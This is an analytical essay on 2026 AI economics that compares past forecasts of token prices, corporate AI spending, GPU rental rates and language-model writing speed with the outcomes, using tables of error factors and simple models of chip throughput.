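By summer many heavy users were cutting back. Amazon and Meta shut down their leaderboards in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the effective price had fallen 41% from its March peak by early September, to $0.68. At that rate, the price would halve about every eight months, less than half as fast as Altman's rule predicts. Frontier models' share of tokens dropped from 53% at its August peak to 45%, and some companies had set cheaper models as the default for all employees.

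Spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 a month, about a third of Huang's target. This fall is less certain because Ramp had just raised its July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000 as late transactions came in, and a similar revision to August would erase most of the decline. August is also a holiday month, which may have reduced spending.

List price cuts accounted for part of the fall. OpenAI's effective price dropped 38% between the start of August and early September, to $0.48, and Anthropic's dropped 22%, to $0.90. Price cuts also changed what people bought. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted two of its three GPT-5.6 models for under three weeks in the summer, daily use of Luna, the cheapest, rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra rose 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, which stayed at its list price, rose about 10%.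 Most of the new business came from other companies' models.

Phillips reported that by 22 October Silicon Data's index was below $1 and Ramp's had fallen 48% from its peak. Ramp's customers had used more tokens in both August and September but spent no more on them. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said he had never seen this before. But corporate card data leaves out much of the spending on AI. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through direct contracts and cloud marketplaces, according to Tunguz, and its total revenue for the first half of 2026 was 13.6 times that of a year earlier.

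### The November figures and the effect of the mix

In November, paid token use rose 79% from October and the average price fell 39%, while spending grew only 8%, down from 40% growth the month before. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), published on 26 November, names no source for these figures.

The earlier figures seem to come from OpenRouter, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Two days later, EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) presented OpenRouter's data as an extension of those figures. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) traces the news of flat spending to a post on OpenRouter's blog. But OpenRouter's figures don't match the earlier ones, which may be because they cover different periods. In the four weeks to mid-November, use rose 39% over the previous four weeks and spending didn't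 grow.

OpenRouter is also a narrow sample. Its figures leave out subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies, free models and customers who bring their own accounts. Its users are mostly developers who switch readily to whatever is cheapest. YipitData found that the average price on OpenRouter fell about 15% in early 2026, while Ramp's index was climbing to its peak.

Most model prices didn't change during the month of the 39% fall. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded every paid model's price daily and found that 309 of 374 stayed the same all month. The other 65 models had 129 price cuts and 123 increases. A few cuts to popular models could still have contributed to the fall, since the count doesn't weight models by use.

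The average can fall this far with no price cuts at all. Suppose that customers buy from just two models, a frontier model at $2 per million tokens and a small one at $0.10:

| | October | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, millions of tokens | 50 | 50 | None |
| Small model, millions of tokens | 50 | 129 | +158% |
| All tokens, millions | 100 | 179 | +79% |
| Spending | $105.00 | $112.90 | +8% |
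| Average price per million | $1.05 | $0.63 | −40% |

This invented market reproduces the November figures almost exactly. Neither price changed and nobody left the frontier model, but people found a lot of new work for the small one. In the real market, the small model's counterparts could include Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which EconoTimes singled out for their higher use.

The result also depends on how the average is weighted. Phillips describes Silicon Data's index as weighted by volume, while Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes it as weighted by expenditure, which gives more weight to expensive models. In the two-model market, an average weighted by expenditure falls only 7%, from $1.91 to $1.78.

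Over a longer period the mix had a milder effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter fell 17% a year as buyers changed models. The usage-weighted price of models already on sale rose about 11% a year, because Google and DeepSeek each raised the promotional launch price of a model after it became popular.

### How the forecasts did

The hindcasts below apply Altman's tenfold yearly fall to each of these series. The two spending rows assume, as the naive budget does, that customers keep using the same number of tokens. Instead of using Altman's rate, the last row extrapolates the rise in Silicon Data's index, which had roughly doubled in the six months to late May.

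| Hindcast | Forecast | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 27% on FrontierMath, April to December 2025 | 4.6-fold fall | 3-fold fall | 1.5 |
| Average price on OpenRouter, 5 January to 16 November 2026 | 7.3-fold fall | 5.8-fold fall | 1.3 |
| Spending on OpenRouter, same dates | 7.3-fold fall | 7.6-fold rise | 55 |
| Average price on Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026 | 69-fold fall | 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold fall | 23 to 32 |
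| Spending on Ramp, same dates | 69-fold fall | 29-fold rise | About 2,000 |
| Silicon Data's average price, late May to late October 2026 | Rise from $2.07 to $3.70 | $0.95 | 0.26 |

Altman's tenfold rule predicted the average price on OpenRouter almost correctly but was far off on the bill. Its accuracy on price was partly luck, because the rule applies to a fixed level of ability, while OpenRouter's average fell largely because the mix of models in use changed. Extrapolating November's 39% fall would have been less accurate than the rule, because a price that fell that much every month would fall almost 400-fold in a year.

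Many investors expected the rise in spending, which they call the Jevons paradox after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applied the idea to AI in June 2026, telling Fortune's readers that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents.

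The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls 1%. If it is above 1, cheaper tokens raise total spending, and if it is below 1, they lower it. OpenRouter's measure was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. Kedrosky describes it as approaching zero, but it was still above 1. These figures overstate how strongly people respond to price, because models improved over the same months and some of the new use would have come without the price cuts. The investors' rule was thus also a trend measured over a short period, and it was weakening by the autumn.

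## Chip rents: the curve that turned upward

Tokens got cheaper in 2026 while the chips that produce them got more expensive to rent. Companies that don't own enough graphics processors (GPUs) rent more by the hour, and if output stays the same, a 40% higher rent raises the chip cost of each token by 40%. Cheaper computing accounts for about 1.4-fold of the yearly fall in token prices, but it reaches customers only if rents fall as chips improve. Many people expected rents to fall this way, and they did until late 2025.

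### How much computing a dollar buys

Performance per dollar is the number of calculations a chip can do per second divided by its price. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives Epoch AI's estimate for leading data-centre chips. To include the rest of the machine, Epoch AI took the launch price of a server with eight GPUs, divided it by eight and adjusted for inflation. At 30 % a year, the cost of a calculation halves every 32 months.

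Epoch AI later used a different method, dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. By this measure, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which halves the cost of a given level of performance every 21 months. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Extrapolating from the slow period would have given a halving time of 12 years.

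Both estimates use purchase prices and the peak speed on the chip's specification sheet. Rent also has to cover electricity, the building and the owner's profit, and it varies with monthly demand for the chip. But an old chip competes with newer ones, so its rent should fall about as fast as performance per dollar improves.

### The forecasts of falling rents

H100s were so scarce in 2023 that some startups paid over $8 an hour for each one, according to *$2 H100s*, an October 2024 article by Cheah, who co-founded a company that runs open models. Nvidia's marketing projected $4 an hour for four years. By early 2024 several providers charged about $2.85, and in August 2024 buyers willing to bid for a few days' use could pay $1 to $2. Cheah estimated that prices were falling by 40% a year or more, halving at least every 16 months, and advised against buying H100s.

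Others gave reasons to expect further falls. In a passage that Willison (2024) reprinted that July, the investor David Cahn compared GPU data centres to airlines, arguing that anyone with enough money can build a data centre, so competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the chips. In March 2025 Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, declared a buyers' market and wrote that technological improvement makes computing cheaper over time. None of them forecast a price for a specific date.

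A similar assumption was behind a dispute about accounting. A company that buys a chip spreads its cost over the years it expects to use it, and many cloud companies chose six. Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, argued in 2025 that big technology companies were overstating the lifetimes of their chips and so inflating their profits. If rents fell 40% a year, an H100 would earn only 8% of its original rent after five years. Cheah's investment model assumed a slower fall, with rents halving over five years. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who runs the price-tracking company Silicon Data, recalled people asking in 2025 why anyone needed a price index when the price of computing would "keep going down forever".

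### What an H100 cost to rent

Most GPU rental happens under private contracts, so advertised prices can mislead. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the range of prices for H100 contracts from its surveys, leaving out the cheapest and the most expensive quarter. These are its figures for one-year contracts:

| Period | Range per GPU-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
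| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

From early 2023 to October 2025 the midpoint of rents fell at a rate that would halve it every 36 months, close to the 32 months that Epoch AI's 30% estimate implies. Six months later, rents were back above their level of spring 2024.

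SemiAnalysis' broader composite index, which gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies, barely changed, going from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. Providers that rent by the hour rarely change their prices, so in a shortage they run out of chips before they charge more. They had sold out by February.

Later figures come from other indexes, which give different prices. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives $3.28 an hour on 7 September from the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October deals at specialist GPU clouds averaged $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The hindcasts below use $2.74, the lower figure, for October 2026.

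| Forecast or hindcast | Implied rent | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $3.05 in early 2023, halving every 32 months | $1.58, October 2025 | $1.70 | 1.1 |
| The same | $1.39, April 2026 | $2.40 | 1.7 |
| From $2.00 in late 2024, falling 40% a year | $0.97, April 2026 | $2.40 | 2.5 |
| From Cheah's $2 in October 2024, falling 40% a year | $0.72, October 2026 | $2.74 | 3.8 |
| From the same $2, halving over five years | $1.52, October 2026 | $2.74 | 1.8 |
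| Nvidia's $4 for four years | $4, October 2026 | $2.74 | 0.69 |
| Rise of October 2025 to March 2026 carried forward | $3.70, October 2026 | $2.74 | 0.74 |

The two rows that start from Cheah's $2 probably overstate the error, because he was quoting the cheapest resellers and the $2.74 is an average. Nvidia's sales pitch, which Cheah dismissed as having evaporated in under 18 months, ended up closer to the actual rent than either of the falling rates he used. A forecast that rents would stay at $2 would have been closer still, off by a factor of 1.4. In April 2026 Latent Space, the newsletter that had published his article, admitted in *H100 prices are melting UP* that the fall had not lasted.

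### Why rents rose

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, attributes the reversal mainly to demand. People had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived, but open models were spreading quickly in late 2025, and H100s run many of them well. Coding agents then added to demand because they reread long histories and run for hours. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. Image and video generators also added to demand.

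Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and SemiAnalysis earns money by advising and connecting people in this market. But spending figures are consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Higher rents account for some of the growth in spending, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster demand is growing than supply. Slower supply growth could also help explain why rents fell until 2025 but not afterwards.

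A memory shortage is the second possible cause of the rise in rents. SemiAnalysis estimates that in early 2026 contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies postponed or cancelled orders. An H100 already in a data centre needs no new memory, so the shortage could raise its rent only by limiting the supply of competing chips. Rents started to climb in the same weeks that demand jumped, which makes the two causes hard to separate. EconoTimes reports that by November the spot price of one kind of storage memory had fallen for three months in a row, including 15% in the last of them, yet H100 rents still rose 6.7% that month. Memory prices alone therefore can't explain the autumn rise in rents.

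Shortages of buildings and power better explain why the shortage of chips lasted than why it began. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that saw rents rise in January 2026 couldn't have a large new site running before 2028. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and that prices of data-centre space and gas turbines had also jumped. In December 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report, warned that Nvidia may soon ship more chips than data centres can install, but uninstalled chips don't lower the rent of those already running.

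AI companies made the shortage worse for everyone else by booking new clusters for up to five years and renewing their contracts for old H100s, which left little capacity for shorter rentals. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), some customers were paying more than the going hourly rate for long contracts to secure the chips. SemiAnalysis concluded that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall.

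They did for several months, at least on some measures. In November some capacity reached the short-term market, and SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% fall in contract rents for B300 and GB300 chips, the newest in wide use. It was the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, lists three sources of new supply. Nvidia was helping partners open more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, was building 3 gigawatts, partly to rent out. New US export rules had freed about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting. By SemiAnalysis' rule of thumb of 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts, the 600 and 300 megawatts together would hold about 430,000 chips.

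SpaceX had already cut the rent on its small Blackwell clusters by up to 35%, according to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, which also reports that Anthropic won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some startups had rented too many servers.

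Yet the hourly rent of a B200, another Blackwell chip, rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December on Ornn's index. Musk attributed the difference to a split market, with rents still rising for large clusters with fast networks and falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs. He has a stake in rents because he both leases out chips and rents them. He was also looking to rent GB300s for his own company, but only ones already switched on. If rents fell 10% every month, they would halve in under seven months, but one month of data is not enough to support a forecast.

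### Was a compute crunch coming?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) tried to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce and whether demand would exceed that supply. The estimate used the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that all of them were running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and that each user got at least 35 tokens a second.

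Like Erdil's formula, the calculation sets the time for each job by whichever takes longer, arithmetic or reading memory. When B users at once send requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output to a rack of 72 GPUs, the arithmetic takes 1.5 × B milliseconds and reading memory takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The two are equal at about 870 users. The rack produces more tokens per second as users are added up to that number, after which its output stays flat.

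Real racks do worse, so Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 test runs. The runs suggested that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. That lowered the estimate from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second per rack. Across all the racks, the total depends heavily on how much text the model has to read first:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | World output per second |
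|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimated demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Meta or Apple, which comes to between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. It estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, based on token counts from Google and across the industry, and that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year.

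At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year. At the high end of the demand estimates, with the longest inputs, demand was already eight times capacity. At the low end, with short inputs, capacity was 100 times demand and would last another four years. The conclusion that a crunch was "likely near" therefore depends mostly on agents with long histories becoming the typical use. It also assumes that demand will keep growing tenfold a year, which is itself a naive extrapolation. Epoch AI acknowledged that token counts mix large and small models, and that its calculations left out efficiency improvements, which make each model cheaper to run and let smaller models do the same tasks.

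Rents had already been rising for months when the analysis appeared, so it can't count as having predicted the increase. Epoch AI did predict that tokens from large models would get more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. Users moved, but the summer's price cuts helped lower what businesses paid per token.

### Cheaper tokens from more expensive chips

On 30 November, Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents and token prices had moved in opposite directions during the year. The average token price fell 39% in November alone, while EconoTimes reports that rents at specialist clouds rose that month by 4.4% for the A100 (the chip before the H100), 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200.

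Both can happen at once because rent is only one part of the price:

price per token = markup × rent per GPU-hour ÷ tokens per GPU-hour

To match November's average price at an unchanged markup (price divided by chip cost), a provider using B200s would have had to produce 1.8 times as many tokens per GPU-hour (1.109 ÷ 0.61) within a month.

Chips and software don't improve that fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power produced about 1.8 times as many tokens. A full year of that progress would offset the 41% rise in the one-year H100 rent between October 2025 and April 2026 and still cut the cost per token by about 20%. H100s probably gained less than the average, though, because some of the improvement came from newer chips.

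November's shift towards small, cheap models can account for the rest, because a GPU generates more tokens per hour when each token uses fewer weights.

Lower markups probably contributed too. Phillips blames cheap open models and the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. The two indexes can't establish that because they track changes in price, not profit. Epoch AI guessed in May that OpenAI kept about half of its price as gross margin, while Kimi sold close to cost, so OpenAI would have had some room to cut prices.

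Rent indexes track new contracts, while many companies still pay rates they agreed to years ago. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had signed for two or three years earlier. Companies that need extra chips at short notice pay the higher rents first, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

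## Language models: how fast they write

A provider can run the same model on the same chips to produce cheap tokens slowly or expensive ones quickly. Prices and rents therefore don't determine how fast a user receives an answer, so that speed needs its own forecast. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley statistician who recommends first-order forecasting, made one in June 2023, when GPT-4 wrote about 12 tokens a second. He expected large models in 2030 to write about 42 tokens a second, or about 1,040 for customers who paid a premium. OpenAI's best model passed 42 in October 2026. The 1,040 figure came from an analysis of chips that Steinhardt published in 2022, and the prices companies now charge for speed don't fit that analysis well.

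### Why more chips don't simply mean more speed

A language model can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499, and its layers also run in order, because each one needs the previous layer's output. A provider with a thousand chips can answer a thousand people at once, but can't use them to write one person's answer a thousand times faster.

Reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic for one user, so providers process many users in a batch that shares each reading. In Steinhardt's example, a small 16-layer network on an Nvidia A100 takes about 400 microseconds (millionths of a second) to produce one token for each of 256 users. Each token takes a fifth longer than it would for a single user but costs about 200 times less.

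Batching helps less as conversations get longer, because the chips also have to read each user's cache of the text so far. Erdil worked this out for Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the chips have to read 36 gigabytes of cache per user for every new token. The weights come to 244 gigabytes, so with more than seven users the caches take longer to read than the weights. At $2 an hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens, and adding users doesn't reduce that. Coding agents, which carry long histories, are therefore expensive to serve quickly, though some models have smaller caches. DeepSeek-V3 stores its cache about six times more compactly.

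### Steinhardt's limit and the price of speed

Several chips can share the work of producing one user's token. Most of the work in each layer is multiplying the data by large grids of weights, called matrices, and each chip can handle one block of each matrix. In Steinhardt's example, splitting a layer among four A100s cuts the layer's computing time from 25 microseconds to 6.

He then asked how far this can go while the chips stay fully busy. Suppose each chip holds a square block of weights, m numbers on a side, and handles b users at once. With 2-byte numbers, it does 2 × m² × b operations and moves 4 × m × b + 2 × m² bytes to and from memory. If the block is too small, the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives. If it is too large, the multiplication takes longer than it needs to. The best size makes the two times equal, which happens when m and b are both 3C ÷ M, where C is the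 chip's arithmetic rate and M its memory bandwidth. Substituting that into either time gives

time per matrix multiplication = 54 × C² ÷ M³

For the A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, the block is about 460 numbers on a side and the multiplication takes 0.6 microseconds.

This holds only if the chips can exchange data quickly enough. Steinhardt derived a second formula for slower networks, which gives 1.2 microseconds per multiplication on a cluster of A100 machines. He raised this estimate to 4 to 5 microseconds to allow for start-up delays and imperfect use of the chips. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so a token would take about 0.7 milliseconds, or roughly 1,400 tokens a second.

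A model can write faster at a higher price per token. If the operator makes the block and the batch k times smaller, the memory traffic on each chip falls k²-fold, so the multiplication finishes k² times sooner. The arithmetic falls k³-fold, so each chip does only 1/k as much useful work per second, which makes each token cost k times as much. Doubling the price per token therefore quadruples the speed. Steinhardt thought this rule would probably hold for speedups of at least 100-fold.

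The formula also gives a way to compare chips, since the fastest multiplication at full use depends only on M³ ÷ C²:

| Chip | Year | C, trillion operations a second | M, trillion bytes a second | M³ ÷ C², millions | Time per multiplication, microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 47 | 1.1 |
| A100, 40 GB | 2020 | 312 | 1.6 | 39 | 1.4 |
| A100, 80 GB | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 87 | 0.6 |
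| H100, Steinhardt's figures | 2022 | 2,000 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| H100, same number format as the others | 2022 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 29 | 1.9 |

By Steinhardt's figures, a fully used H100 is 12 times slower at this than the A100 it replaced. Much of the gap arises because Steinhardt uses the H100's rate for 8-bit numbers, 2,000 trillion operations per second, but the other chips' rates for 16-bit numbers. With Erdil's 16-bit figure of 1,000 trillion, the H100 is three times slower.

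At full capacity, the H100 still writes more slowly than the A100 because Nvidia raised arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth. The H100 is nevertheless the better chip, since by the k² rule an operator could run it at 58% of capacity to match the A100's speed and do almost twice as much arithmetic per second as a fully used A100. But growth in chips' advertised operations per second would have been a very poor guide to how fast models would write.

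### Why the k² rule breaks down

If the rule held without limit, a provider could sell 16 times the speed for four times the price, and someone surely would have. Erdil set out to explain why nobody did. His answer is the delay in passing messages between chips. Chips that share a multiplication have to add up their partial results before the next one can start. Each exchange takes about a microsecond however little data it carries, and more chips need more exchanges. In the simpler version of his model, with n chips:

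time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (n × M)

The first term is the time spent on messages, with four exchanges per layer, and the second is the time spent reading weights. Here is the calculation for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, on H100s:

| Chips | Messages, milliseconds | Reading, milliseconds | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
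| 1 (if the model fitted) | 0 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, each extra chip makes the answer slower, so paying more cannot speed it up. The same formula gives a maximum of 148 tokens a second for GPT-3 and, based on an outside report of its design, 56 for GPT-4.

Erdil's full model adds the time to start each operation and realistic limits on memory and arithmetic. It also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and the large one accepts each token 80% of the time, the large model runs about once for every three tokens. Speculative decoding is the main way to avoid writing one token at a time, and it roughly doubled the speed of the largest Llama model at a similar cost.

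Providers rarely run at the maximum. Erdil found that market prices in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token eight to sixteen times as much when it came twice as fast. On that assumption, he calculated the speed at which each model gives the best value:

| Model, on H100s with drafting | Fastest possible, tokens per second | Best value, tokens per second | Cost per million tokens at best value |
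|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 106 | 61 | $4.53 |

New hardware increases writing speed slowly. Erdil found that speed at a fixed cost rose about 25% per generation across three generations of Nvidia chips. At that rate, with a new generation about every 28 months, speed would double in about seven years.

Once an operator has chosen the best number of chips, speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Groq's chips for running language models store the weights in on-chip memory and read them at up to 80 trillion bytes a second, about 24 times the H100's rate. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and in 2024 Groq was two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia service. Each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of them.

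*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from early 2024, uses a simpler calculation and gets a lower speed limit than Steinhardt's 1,400 tokens a second. On an A100, any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A large model might need 200 of these in a row, which comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. Steinhardt had assumed 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication, which is about the minimum for any multiplication. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from this assumption about how small a piece of work a chip can do efficiently.

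### The forecast for 2030

Steinhardt stated his 2023 forecast in multiples of human speed. He took the speed of human thought to be 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second, which is also close to how fast people read and listen. The study behind that number also estimated that people think in fragments, which would come to about 4,200 words a minute if spelled out as full sentences. A model that writes 42 tokens a second is five times as fast as a person by Steinhardt's measure, but less than half as fast by the full-sentence measure.

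To measure the models' speed, he and a colleague asked them to count upwards, cut them off after a set number of tokens, and fitted a line to the times so that the start-up delay didn't distort the result. In early April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 8.2 tokens a second and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 27. In a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, the time per token grew in proportion to size raised to the power 0.6, close to the square-root rule that Erdil later found for larger models.

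Larger models would therefore reduce speed, while better chips and software would increase it. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt was still very unsure which effect would be larger. He chose five times human speed, about 42 tokens a second, partly because faster text would be of little extra use. His 25th and 75th percentiles were 0.5 and 20 times human speed, or 4 and 167 tokens a second. The figure of 1,040 tokens a second comes from applying the k² rule with k equal to 5, which multiplies the speed by 25.

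Steinhardt's post also reported that GPT-4 had sped up from 8.2 tokens a second to 12 between early April and June, a 1.46-fold gain in two months, or a doubling every 3.7 months. Naively extrapolating that rate to December 2026 gives about 34,000 tokens a second. Steinhardt mentioned the gain only as a sign that there was room to improve, so this projection was made in hindsight.

A simple calculation would have ruled out a speed of 34,000 tokens a second in 2023. At that speed, each token takes 29 microseconds, so a model that needs 200 multiplications in a row would have 0.15 microseconds for each. An A100 needs 30 times as long for the smallest multiplication. GPT-4's early gain presumably came from OpenAI tuning a new product and adding capacity for it, like the gains in Stable Diffusion's first months.

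### Speeds in late 2026

OpenAI raised the default speed of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol for subscribers from 30 to 50 tokens a second in early October, according to the Chinese technology report *OpenAI宣布GPT-6提速50%，额度却被锤只有Claude的1/5* (机器之心, 2026). OpenAI called this roughly 50% faster, though it is a 67% increase. Heavy users had been complaining that the models were slow and that their usage allowances were too small, and it is hard to fix both problems with the same chips.

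Rival models run at similar speeds. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), the chip company Cerebras compares its 750 tokens a second with measurements by Artificial Analysis, and the comparison implies about 68 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released faster versions. Fable 5.2, from November, writes up to 30% faster than 5.1, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). These speeds are close to the 61 tokens a second that Erdil calculated as the best value for GPT-4 on H100s. The agreement may be partly luck, since nobody outside the companies knows how large the new models are.

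The 750 tokens a second came from a service announced in August in OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). It runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras processors, each made from an entire silicon wafer, with memory spread among the arithmetic units. This shortens both delays in Erdil's formula, because the weights are stored near the arithmetic units and one processor replaces many chips that would have to exchange messages. OpenAI says the service is up to 14 times as fast as its Standard service, which puts Standard at about 54 tokens a second. Only selected customers had access.

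Ordinary GPUs got part of the way there within two months. On 1 October OpenAI began selling an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra that is up to eight times as fast as Standard. It runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, attributes the speed to software that OpenAI tuned with the help of its own models. Harris works for Nvidia and so has reason to stress that customers don't need specialised chips. If Standard ran at 30 to 50 tokens a second, Ultrafast could reach 240 to 400, faster than any maximum Erdil calculated for large models on H100s. A Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs directly, while an H100 server links eight, which removes many of the slowest messages between chips.

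Small models can run faster than any of these. In July 2026 the fastest model on Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second, more than twice the speed of the next. Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which refines many tokens at once, so it largely avoids the limit of generating one token at a time.

### What companies charge for speed

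In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic sold the same model at several speeds, so their prices allow a rough test of the k² rule. The March prices for OpenAI come from Discourse's *Service tiers on Open AI providers*, and those for Anthropic come from *Fast Mode* (2026) on Dogwiz blog, a personal blog that summarises Anthropic's documentation. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* reports Anthropic's May announcement that the same speedup was now three times cheaper, which lowered the premium from sixfold to about double. OpenAI's July and October prices are in its *Fast mode* and *Flagship models*, and the Standard price they are based on is in its *GPT-6 Astra*.

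| Service | Date | Price, against standard | Speed, against standard | Speed by the k² rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI priority, GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 2× | 1.5× | 4× |
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus | March 2026 | 6× | 2.5× | 36× |
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 2× | 2.5× | 4× |
| OpenAI Fast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 2× | 2.5× | 4× |
| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 6× | 8× | 36× |

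Every service falls short of the rule, and those with larger premiums fall further short, as expected from Erdil's message delays. The test is rough because a premium includes profit as well as chip time, and early customers for speed may be willing to pay a lot. Anthropic cut its premium from sixfold to double without changing the speed, which suggests that much of the original premium had little to do with cost. Premiums are also still changing. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March.

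The advertised speeds are also upper limits. OpenAI advertises Fast mode as "up to" 2.5 times faster and makes no service guarantee about its speed for GPT-6 Astra. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may run some requests at Standard speed, for the Standard price.

### How the speed forecasts did

For speed, an error factor below 1 means that the forecast was too optimistic.

| Forecast or hindcast | Tokens per second | Late 2026 | Error factor |
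|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, standard speed in 2030 | 42 | 50, GPT-6 Astra | 1.2, three years early |
| Steinhardt, premium speed in 2030 | 1,040 | 750, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 0.72, three years early |
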